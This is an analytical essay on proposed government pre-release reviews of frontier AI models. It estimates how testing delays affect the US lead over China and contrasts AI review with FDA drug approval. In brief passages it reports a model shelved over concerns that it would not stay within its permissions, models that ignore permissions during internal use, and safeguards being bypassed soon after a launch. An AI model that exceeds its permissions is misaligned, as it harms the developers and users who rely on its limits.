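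The extra delay depends mainly on when the government gets the model. Suppose a developer needs four weeks for its own tests and the government needs 30 days. If both start on the same day, the government's review delays the launch by two days. If the government starts only after the developer has finished, the review delays the launch by 30 days.

Full overlap is unlikely. Evaluators can measure a model's capabilities while the developer is still building its safeguards, but they cannot test the safeguards until they are finished. If they find a serious flaw, the developer needs time to fix it and the evaluators need time to check the fix. Anthropic has promised to give the government early access to its models and their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to work with the evaluators. That should shorten the part of the review that cannot overlap.

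Companies have also held models back for longer than the government did in June. Anthropic announced Mythos in April and was still limiting it to partners on 2 June, when it added another 150 organisations. By then the public had waited at least a month because of the company's own caution, while the government held back GPT-5.6 for 13 days and Fable 5 for 18. If developers would hold back their most dangerous models for a month anyway, a 30-day review that ran at the same time would add little delay.

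That argument is weaker for developers that test less. If a company planned only one week of safety tests, a 30-day review would delay it by about three more weeks, even if the tests and the review started together. The review would delay the least careful developers most, but it would also add the most testing to their models.

These waits are all short compared with a drug review. Drugs approved in 2019 spent an average of nine months in review, which is three times the limit in the May draft and nine times the limit in the signed order. The waits differ as much in legal force and in what they stop as they do in length.

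| Wait | Length | Legal force | What it stopped or would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft order, May 2026 | Up to 90 days | Voluntary; Trump did not sign it | Release of the most cyber-capable models |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Up to 30 days, plus a partner phase of no set length | Voluntary; no penalty for staying out | Release to trusted partners, and so to the public |
| GPT-5.6 preview | 13 days | Government request, which OpenAI accepted | Public release; about 20 partners had access |
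| Fable 5 shutdown | 18 days until the government lifted the controls | Binding export-control letter on disputed legal grounds | All customers' use of a model already released |
| Developers' own testing | Several weeks | Company decision | Public release |
| Anthropic's limits on Mythos, from April 2026 | At least a month | Company decision | Public release; selected partners had access |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days | Company policy | Use of a new frontier model to improve future ones |
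| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | Company decision | The start of pretraining for its next model |
| Amodei's proposal, November 2026 | Perhaps 60 to 90 days | Would be binding if Congress passed it | Use of a much stronger model to build the next |

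## How a testing delay could shrink the American lead over China

A testing delay of a few weeks matters little if American models are a year ahead of Chinese ones, but a lot if they are only a month ahead. The effect also depends on whether the developer keeps building its next model during the tests.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure China's lag on a given day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score so far and counts the time since the best American score was last at or below it. It treats scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4, and never fell below four months.

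For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's later data. The first American model to beat that score by more than a point was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind on the day it came out. If Chinese companies had released nothing better for another three months, the lag would have grown to eight months.

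The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing office, measures the lag when it tests a new Chinese model. This tends to give a shorter lag than a daily average, which also counts the days between Chinese releases, when the lag grows. CAISI uses item response theory, a method from exam marking, to estimate the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. On its scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so an even chance becomes about 91 percent. CAISI then finds the American model with the same ability and compares release dates.

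Z.ai, another Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cyber tasks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In April, CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a third Chinese company, was about eight months behind the leading American models.

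The change from eight months to six is weak evidence that China was catching up. The estimates imply that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the American frontier of August 2025 and that GLM-5.2 matched the frontier of December, four months later. But in CAISI's July results, the two models' scores differ by about two percentage points or less on all seven software, science and mathematics tests, and DeepSeek's model scored slightly higher on one of CAISI's own software tests. GLM-5.2's better cyber results and a possible change in CAISI's mix of tests may explain part of the four-month gap, but small differences in score can move these estimates by months.

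Other estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, so this gap is a reasonable guide to the gap between the countries. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts open-weight models four to seven months behind in cyber ability as of July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI also found that a Moonshot model from October matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June, on three simulated networks. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a lag of three to twelve months.

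| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023–25 | 7 months on average; range 4–14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months overall; 4 in cyber |
| AISI | Open and closed models in cyber, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
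| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro in cyber, October 2026 | About 4 months |
| Huxiu | Chinese and American models, 2026 | 3–12 months |

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. The gap is small on tests that both countries' models nearly ace. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, and Anthropic's far stronger Mythos Preview scored 92.9. But when CAISI asked the models to rewrite software in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview 80. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, puts the performance gap at about 3 percent. Converting that figure into months requires knowing how hard the tests were.

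Developers also choose tests that suit their models. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, reviewed the 35 results Moonshot published for Kimi K3 in July. The model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been public for only a week, on 19 of them. NIST published its *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week later. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall in that assessment, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. The government testers had no product to sell, so their result is better evidence about cyber ability than Moonshot's, but they did not test everything a customer might want.

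China can be ahead of some leading American companies while trailing the best one. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Moonshot's October model overtook Meta's Muse Wonder and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an independent index.

These estimates mostly use release dates, so they would be flawed even with a perfect set of tests. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, and Chinese companies may too. If an American company holds back a finished model for a month, the measured lead falls by a month, even though the delay has not helped Chinese companies build better models.

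Seven months is a reasonable working figure for the overall lead, and four for cyber. Either could be wrong by several months.

### If developers keep working during the review

Suppose American companies finish a new model every four months and Chinese companies match each one seven months later. American companies finish models in months 0, 4 and 8, and Chinese companies match them in months 7, 11 and 15. If each American model then spends a month in review, the public gets the models in months 1, 5 and 9, and the lead is six months each time instead of seven.

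This is parallel review: the company uses the finished model internally and starts on the next one while the government tests it. If L is the original lead and d is the delay, both in months:

public lead = L − d

A mandatory review shrinks the American lead over China once, no matter how many models follow. A 30-day review cuts the lead from seven months to six, and a 90-day review cuts it to four. If the developer would have spent part of that time on its own tests, the lead shrinks only by the extra delay. The company's private lead, measured from when it finishes the model, is still seven months.

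Parallel review can still remove most of a short lead. Starting from four months, the estimate for cyber, a 90-day delay leaves one.

### If the next model has to wait

In serial review, work on the next model stops until the review ends. If a development cycle normally takes c months and a review takes d months, each cycle now takes c + d months, and the company falls another d months behind its original schedule with each model.

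A rival that keeps its old pace catches up once the delays add up to the original lead. That takes L/d cycles, each lasting c + d months:

time to close the lead = L(c + d) / d

With a seven-month lead and a four-month cycle, a one-month review would let China catch up in 7 × 5 / 1, or 35 months, and a three-month review in 7 × 7 / 3, or about 16 months. If the government stopped American development altogether, China would catch up in seven months, and the formula approaches that figure as the review length d becomes very large.

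| Serial delay per model | From a 7-month lead | From a 4-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 63 months | 36 months |
| 1 month | 35 months | 20 months |
| 2 months | 21 months | 12 months |
| 3 months | 16 months | 9 months |

David Sacks's warning that "every month counts" applies much more to serial review, which holds up research, than to parallel review, which doesn't. But the June executive order and the limits on GPT-5.6 delayed or would delay release, not research. The Fable 5 shutdown was partly serial because it also affected work inside Anthropic.

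Amodei's proposal is designed to make developers wait up to about 90 days before building their next model. If researchers using older models got half as much done as usual, a three-month wait would set them back a month and a half, and a seven-month lead would last about 26 months instead of 16. The lead would also last about 26 months if the rule stopped all work for three months but applied only to every second model. Amodei's rule would therefore put more of the lead at risk than the government's 30-day framework does, although he also wants to preserve that lead.

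The formula assumes that the delay applies to every American company. If it applied to only one, another American company could take over as the leader, and the national lead might hardly change.

### How much capability a month is worth

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The increase over d months is therefore:

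factor = 2^(d / 3.6)

The length of tasks that models can do, their horizon, grows by a factor of about 1.21 in one month and 1.78 in three. Public models now have a horizon of about 27 hours. A one-month parallel delay would reduce that to about 22 hours, and a three-month delay to about 15. At the same growth rate, a seven-month lead means American models can do tasks about 3.8 times as long as Chinese models can.

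A serial delay slows the growth of the time horizon. If a one-month delay stretches each four-month cycle to five months, the doubling time rises from 3.6 months to 4.5. Over a year, the time horizon would grow about sixfold instead of tenfold. With a three-month delay in each cycle, it would grow less than fourfold.

METR's estimate of the doubling time is much more certain than its estimates of the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, so the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.19 to 1.24 in one month. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be biased if METR used more skilled people to time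 the harder tasks.

A bigger question is whether these tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the exaggeration were constant, the doubling time would be the same, and so would the effect of a month's delay. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. If so, a month's delay reduces the time horizon in practice by less than a factor of 1.21.

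Epoch AI's index gives a less dramatic picture. Epoch found that the best score had risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.2 points a month. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by eight points on average in early 2026, so a month's delay would equal about a seventh of that gap. At that rate, eight points is nearly seven months of progress, although Epoch itself estimated the lag at four months. Even with a single index, the length of the lead depends on how one converts points into time.

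### Whether China would keep its old pace

An American review would probably affect Chinese developers too, because they learn from American models. The calculations so far leave out this effect. One way Chinese companies learn is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of doing this on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web.

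A company cannot distil a model it has no access to, so delaying an American release can also delay the Chinese model that follows it. If the Chinese delay is half as long, a one-month parallel review cuts a seven-month lead to six and a half months, and a one-month serial review closes the lead in 70 months, rather than the 35 it would take if Chinese releases weren't delayed. If the two delays are equal, the lead doesn't shrink.

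Nobody has published a good measurement of that share. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report from November, cites one American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, delaying an American release should slow China down too, which weakens the argument that review would give China the lead. Chinese companies could still distil older models or train on other data, so they would probably be delayed by less than the American release.

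Chips may matter more than either country's reviews. In November America began requiring licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that month that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost access to those chips entirely. If that halved China's annual progress, China would make six months' worth of progress a year at its old pace. American companies would make 9.6 months' worth under a one-month serial review and 6.9 under a three-month one, so the American lead would grow in both cases.

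Moonshot is only one company, and the report relies on unnamed sources and describes a complete loss of access. A company that released models less often might also improve more with each release. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a lower figure of up to nine months behind because of chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. An increase in the lead from seven months to nine would offset a two-month parallel delay but would not offset a serial delay for long.

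Chinese developers also face release controls. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the government. Research that does not lead to a public service is exempt, so developers can continue research while a public release is under review. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) argues that China already has the means to hold back a model as capable as Mythos. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities have also begun building a state-led safety benchmark, which covers problems such as data leaks and false answers.

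Estimates of the American lead compare release dates, so they already include any time Chinese models spent waiting for approval. Adding those waits to the lead would count them twice. Chinese controls would lengthen the lead only if they became stricter. If both countries added a month of parallel review, the public lead would not change.

### Sales, research and military use

A shorter public lead does harm mainly by reducing sales. While a new American model waits, customers can keep using the previous one, so the company loses only the extra sales the new model would have brought. Suppose its revenue doubles every year entirely because its models improve. If every release comes a month late, revenue at any given time will be about 6 percent lower than it would have been, or about 16 percent lower with a three-month delay. The true loss is probably smaller, since revenue also grows when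 more people learn to use the models a company already has.

Much of that loss would not go to China, because many customers of a company whose model is in review will turn to another American company. If all American companies have to wait, Chinese ones have a better chance of winning those customers, because they can publish a model's weights without US government approval. A foreign drug company, by contrast, has to wait for the FDA just as an American one does. Even so, low prices may attract more customers than a month's difference in quality. According to Huxiu's translation, some Chinese models cost as little as a seventeenth as much as comparable American models, and this has already won them many users.

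Lower sales could eventually slow research, since companies use revenue to buy chips and hire researchers, though investors may cover a temporary shortfall. A delayed release also postpones what companies learn from how people use their products. A parallel review can therefore affect research only indirectly, whereas a serial review slows it directly, even if the company loses no sales.

Military advantage depends even less on the public release date. The government receives the model at the start of a review, months before a Chinese company is likely to match it. Access for testing doesn't include permission to use the model in operations, but the government could negotiate that permission before the public launch. How soon the armed forces can put a new model to use probably matters more than whether it is released a month later. The same applies to China. According to Huxiu, Chinese models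 can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but their energy use and slow responses have limited deployment.

Defence against cyberattacks is an exception, because most of the computers at risk belong to private companies. AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as advance notice of when attackers will have a capability without safeguards. If that lag is four months and a review takes three, most defenders will have only one month to use the American model to find and fix their weaknesses. Early access for trusted partners protects some of them, but a small hospital or a local water company is unlikely to be a partner.

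### The case that weeks matter

The best argument that even a few weeks matter is that AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this from inside the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent progress from speeding up further, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

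In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) drew on these results to forecast that automated researchers would probably arrive in 2027. These are AIs so capable that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. If the forecast is right, a lead of the same number of months would soon mean a much larger gap in capability. For example, if the doubling time for time horizons fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, a one-month lead would mean time horizons 1.47 times as long instead of 1.21, and a seven-month lead about 15 times as long instead of 4. The country that automated research first could pull far ahead before the other automated it too.

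A short serial delay at that stage could greatly reduce the American lead. The United States would lose a month of unusually fast progress, and China might automate its own research first if it had stolen or copied the key methods. The lead might also be much shorter than seven months by then. If it had fallen to six weeks, a 30-day parallel review would remove two thirds of the public lead, and two 30-day serial reviews would remove all of the lead in research.

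The evidence for this case is uncertain. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that what METR saw had several plausible interpretations. The forecast for 2027 also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Naam's comparison suggests that progress may be slower on real work than on benchmarks.

Even if the forecast is right, it is mainly a reason to avoid long serial reviews when the lead is short. If America had a seven-month lead and a review delayed it by one month, it would still automate research six months before China. A parallel review would not directly delay that automation, because the company could use its newest model for research from the day the model was finished. Testing a model first would also be worth more if models were about to start improving themselves that quickly, because a mistake in one could spread to its successors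 within weeks.

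## Where reviewing an AI model differs from reviewing a medicine

Even if a review has no effect on the American lead, the harm from a month's delay may be larger or smaller for an AI model than for a drug. It depends on how soon a better product replaces the one under review, how well tests predict harm, who gets hurt, and whether the maker can use the product early or withdraw it later. These differences matter to the debate over an "FDA for AI", an idea proposed since at least 2017.

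### The debate over an "FDA for AI"

David Sacks told the G20 in September 2026 that an FDA-style agency for AI "would be a disaster for us", according to IANS's *US rejects ‘FDA for AI’ at G20* (2026). He said that new medicines and aircraft can take years to win approval, while AI companies introduce new models every two months. He preferred to rely on existing laws against fraud, discrimination and defective products, and to regulate AI products once they had succeeded and people understood their effects better. He doubted that the young founders of Google and Meta could have got their products through an approval process in Washington. But he was open to audits and disclosure requirements.

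Out of Control adds that large companies can pay for lawyers and withstand delays, while startups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot. It also argues that requiring government approval before release may violate the First Amendment, because AI models produce speech.

Thomas found that drug regulation devastated the research productivity of small companies, which supports the objection that regulating AI would hurt small companies too. But most proposals for frontier models would affect few of them. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for an approval system, would cover only models trained with computing power above a high threshold. When the plan appeared, the most capable models already cost over $100 million to train. Two students building a new search engine would not have needed approval under it. The objection is much stronger against a rule that covers every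 AI product.

Geoffrey Hinton wants an approval system for AI like the FDA's. He said that convincing the FDA costs about a billion dollars and that AI should face at least that kind of requirement, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese report of his remarks.

The AI Now Institute, a research group, brought together experts on drugs and AI to consider what AI regulation could learn from the FDA. It published their main points in *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* and a longer analysis in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). The institute takes no position on whether America needs a new agency, and calls an FDA for AI "a blunt metaphor", but it thinks some of the FDA's methods are worth copying. A regulator has most influence before a product goes on sale, because the company cannot earn anything from it until it complies. AI policy has concentrated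 on harm, whereas the FDA also requires evidence that a drug works, and without evidence of benefits nobody can tell whether a product's risks are worth taking.

Later proposals differ in how much they resemble drug approval. *Certified Safe* borrows mainly from aircraft certification. A company would need permission before training a model. During training, it would agree with the regulator on requirements and tests for each one, and it could release the model only after passing them. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body that would test models for up to 30 days before release. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports that companies would take part voluntarily at first, but testing would later become a condition of release in America. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would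 put federal examiners inside AI companies, as the government does at large banks and nuclear plants. The examiners would check safeguards while the company builds the model, which should leave less to do at the end.

In a 2024 paper, Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined when approval regulation suits AI. Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the FDA's deadlines, had earlier worked with Grimmer and Lomazoff on *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (2009), which defined this kind of regulation by the regulator's power to make companies run experiments and its power to keep a product off the market. These powers are useful for AI only if experiments can reveal the important dangers and controlling release also controls the risk.

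### How quickly models become obsolete

If a model lasts 12 months, which is within the range given in *Out of Control*, a 30-day review uses up 8 percent of that time and a 90-day review uses up 25 percent. For a drug that would otherwise have 12 years of patent protection left, a nine-month review uses up about 6 percent. A one-month review therefore takes a slightly larger share of the model's life than a nine-month review takes of the drug's remaining patent protection.

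However, this comparison assumes that only one company has to wait. If every model waits a month, its replacement also arrives a month late, so each model still has 12 months on the market. Customers can also keep using the previous model while they wait, whereas an AIDS patient waiting for AZT in 1987 had no earlier AIDS drug to take.

Sacks's long queue would form only if models arrived faster than reviewers could test them. Companies submitted 132 drug applications in 1975, whereas AI models have recently arrived at a rate of 24 a year (six in three months). *Certified Safe* gives this small number as a reason approval could work. But each model needs skilled evaluators, and the Council on Foreign Relations warns that most of them work in the private sector. If the regulator has too few staff, a backlog could still form, as it did at the FDA in the 1980s.

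Unlike drugs, models also change after release. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that a single certification does not work for systems that change between tests. But reviewing every update would cause many more delays and could keep safety improvements from users. Under a strict approval rule, for example, Fable 5's customers might have had to wait for a second review before getting the filter that Anthropic added after the shutdown. A regulator could avoid this by exempting updates that only strengthen safeguards.

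Because new AI models quickly replace old ones, each month of review costs AI companies more, especially if some competitors do not have to wait. Customers lose less from the delay as long as they have a good older model.

### How well tests predict harm

In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to people who have the disease and measure what happens to them. Trials miss some harms, but they test the drug much as doctors will use it. AI models have no single use, and the AI Now Institute doubts that anyone can list all the harms a general-purpose model might cause, let alone test for them. *Certified Safe* adds that some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, so tests on an older model may not predict what the next one can do.

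AI tests can be larger than drug trials, which are too small to find very rare injuries. An automated test can send a model a million requests, which gives it a 63 percent chance of finding a failure that occurs once in a million requests. Evaluators also do not have to wait for an illness to develop.

But the 63 percent applies only if the test requests resemble real ones, and attackers keep changing their approach until something works. Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, despite the long testing beforehand.

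Testing for a dangerous ability is easier than testing whether safeguards will hold. If a model breaks into a practice network, evaluators know it can, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that it can't, because someone with better tools or instructions might get it to succeed. Tests can also reveal problems serious enough to stop a release. IT之家 reported in October that OpenAI had shelved its newest model after testing raised concerns about whether it would follow users' instructions and stay within its permissions.

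Evaluators can run many AI tests at once, so they probably find most of what testing can reveal in the first few weeks. Further months of testing would add less than they do in a drug trial, where some harms appear only with time. A long delay is therefore harder to justify for an AI model than for a medicine, although a short one may prevent a lot of harm.

The AI Now Institute would apply FDA methods mainly to particular applications. A tool that reads medical scans has a defined task, so evaluators can compare its results with those of doctors. If the review took six months, hospitals would wait for that tool, but everyone could keep using the underlying model. Reviewing applications would reduce the harm from delay, but it would not stop someone from using the model directly for a cyberattack.

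### Who gets hurt

Most drugs can harm only the people who take them, but AI can also hurt people who never chose to use it. The AI Now Institute says organisations use AI in areas such as hiring, insurance and health care to make decisions about people who often cannot opt out. The victims of a cyberattack may have no connection with the company whose AI the attacker used.

Users and developers receive most of the benefits of a model while other people bear much of the risk, as *Certified Safe* points out, so users and developers have too little reason to wait voluntarily. This also weakens the argument for letting buyers decide for themselves, as Gieringer wanted to do with unapproved drugs that carried warnings. A warning helps a patient decide whether to take a drug, but it doesn't protect a hospital whose records someone steals with the help of AI.

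A new model can also benefit people who never use AI. When a hospital uses one to fix vulnerabilities in its software, its patients are safer, so a delay that leaves those vulnerabilities unfixed harms them too. The government can reduce this harm by giving defenders access first, as the June order allows. Early access for defenders can also make the later public release safer for others.

Harm to third parties is therefore a stronger reason to delay an AI model than to delay most drugs, as long as the people who need the model for defence can already use it.

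### Taking a product back

*Certified Safe* recounts that in 1937 the FDA had to send nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the sulfanilamide elixir, because the manufacturer had shipped 633 crates of it around the country.

A hosted model, which runs on computers that the developer controls, is much easier to withdraw than a medicine. Anthropic cut off every Fable 5 customer in June without having to collect anything. The developer can also monitor how people use the model and block a particular kind of misuse, while a drug company usually has to rely on doctors to notice and report a problem. Early release with monitoring is therefore a better alternative to a long review for hosted models than for many drugs.

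Shutting down a model does not recover stolen data or undo an attack, and a sudden shutdown may harm businesses that depend on the model. The AI Now Institute found that the FDA's power falls sharply once a drug is on sale, and a government might likewise hesitate to withdraw a model that millions of people use.

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot take the model back. Patients eventually use up or throw away the last bottles of a dangerous medicine, but the weights are a computer file that people can copy indefinitely. Anyone who has a copy can run the model without the developer's permission, even after the developer releases a safer version.

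A mistake is therefore much more harmful with published weights, so a delay before publication is easier to justify. The developer could reduce the harm from the delay by offering a hosted version while evaluators continue to test the weights. Customers could then use the model, and the developer could still switch it off. This would not help researchers who need the weights themselves, or small developers that cannot afford to host a model for the public.

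The value of the delay also depends on which models are already available. If someone can download an equally capable Chinese model, holding back an American one prevents little harm. American reviewers could still learn about the danger during the delay, but they could not remove the Chinese model from people's computers.

Theft creates a similar problem even when the developer never intends to publish the weights. *Certified Safe* cites research by RAND, an American policy institute, that found AI companies' security inadequate against the most capable attackers, such as foreign governments. A thief could copy the weights as soon as training finished, before a review of the finished model had started. *Certified Safe* would therefore require companies to have their security approved before training begins.

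### Use before approval

While an AI developer waits for approval to sell a finished model, it can use the model to make its own work more productive. A drug company can test an unapproved drug and perhaps sell it abroad, but it cannot use the drug to make its laboratories more productive. The wait therefore costs an AI developer less than it would cost a drug company, as long as the developer can keep using the model internally.

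A review before public release comes too late to prevent harm from internal use. A model that ignores its permissions could damage the developer's own systems, and a mistake in its work could affect the next model. *Certified Safe* lists five main challenges for an approval system, the first of which is that companies may use models without permission, for instance internally.

Drug regulation had a similar gap until 1962, when Congress extended it from sales to human experiments. Some people now want AI developers to evaluate a model before using it to build the next one. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, considers this more practical than banning recursive self-improvement, though he is generally wary of new regulation. A ban would have to define what it prohibited, and he asks whether it would cover a coding agent that improves part of the training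 process. But he asks who would set the criteria for an internal evaluation and decide whether a model had met them.

A rule restricting internal use would address a risk that a release review misses, but it would also make further development wait for testing instead of continuing alongside it. That would threaten the American lead much more than a delayed release. Examiners inside the company might reduce the harm by letting lower-risk work continue while they tested the model. Whether a delay is less harmful for AI than for drugs therefore depends largely on whether the rule restricts sale or internal use.

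### Approval as a source of trust

All these comparisons treat approval as a burden on the seller. Katz (2007), in *Pharmaceutical Lemons*, argues that approval can also help companies with good products by making their claims believable. Neither patients nor doctors can easily tell from experience whether a drug works.

Katz applies the economist George Akerlof's theory of a "market for lemons", in which bad products drive out good ones. Suppose half of all new drugs are worth $100 to a patient and cost $60 to supply, and the other half are worthless. Patients who cannot tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, $50. Companies with good drugs then lose money and leave the market, and once patients realise this, they stop buying new drugs. If a trusted regulator identifies the good drugs, companies can sell them for up to $100, so a market for good drugs can exist even if testing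 adds $20 to the cost of each treatment.

Companies could pay a private body to certify their drugs, but buyers may distrust a certifier that depends on the companies it certifies. Katz notes that in the early 1950s the American Medical Association stopped publishing lists of useless drugs because of concerns about advertising revenue. A government agency can be more independent and can punish companies that cheat.

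Carpenter and colleagues reached a related conclusion with a mathematical model. A company in the model knows more about its product than the regulator does, but neither knows its true quality. They learn more from experiments that either succeed or fail:

expected quality = successes / trials

Suppose the company's existing evidence is equivalent to four successes in ten trials, for an expected quality of 0.40, and the regulator requires 0.41. The company has to run another experiment. If it succeeds, expected quality rises to 5/11, or about 0.45, which meets the requirement. A company that starts with three successes needs two more, for an expected quality of 5/12, or about 0.42. Without the regulator, neither company would have to produce this extra evidence. In the model, the evidence makes consumers more willing to try new products and quicker to switch to better ones, even if approval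 hardly improves average quality.

The theory explains how approval could help sellers, but not whether the benefit exceeds the cost. Katz calls this a neglected benefit that needs more research, and Carpenter and colleagues warn that their model leaves out some of the costs of regulation. If proof of effectiveness had greatly increased doctors' confidence, the average new drug should have sold better after 1962, but its share of sales fell slightly. The new limits on advertising may have hidden some of the gain, and the earlier safety requirement had already given doctors some reason to trust new drugs.

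Approval also creates less trust if the regulator accepts weak evidence. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Innovation Politics at the FDA* (2026) argues that the FDA has significantly lowered its standards in some areas and that companies have moved towards those areas. A doctor who knows only that the FDA approved a drug cannot tell how strong the evidence was.

Buyers of AI models can check more for themselves than buyers of medicine can. A programmer can give several models the same task and see which ones produce working code. But it is much harder to find out whether a model will leak confidential information, resist an attack, or follow instructions when nobody is monitoring it. Independent tests of these behaviors could make cautious customers, such as banks and hospitals, more willing to buy.

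The reviews under the June order are unlikely to build trust the way drug approval is supposed to. A customer cannot learn much from classified tests of cyber capabilities, and a model too weak to help an attacker may still give poor medical advice. To build trust, evaluators would have to publish results about qualities customers care about.

Who pays for the tests would also matter. The Council on Foreign Relations compares an industry-funded AI reviewer with the credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis after taking payment from the companies whose debt they rated. It would let the industry pay for shared testing equipment but not for setting the safety standards. It also expects that allied governments would be reluctant to accept an American industry body as the judge of international standards. If foreign customers trusted the results, American companies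 might win some sales from cheaper Chinese models, which would offset part of the cost of a later release.

These benefits may not require a mandatory wait. A developer could release a hosted model immediately and publish independent test results a month later, so that cautious customers could wait while others used the model. Katz similarly argues that a mandatory standard for drugs can exclude a product that some informed buyers would still choose. That is a good reason to make testing voluntary when only the buyer bears the risk, but not when a release could seriously harm other people.
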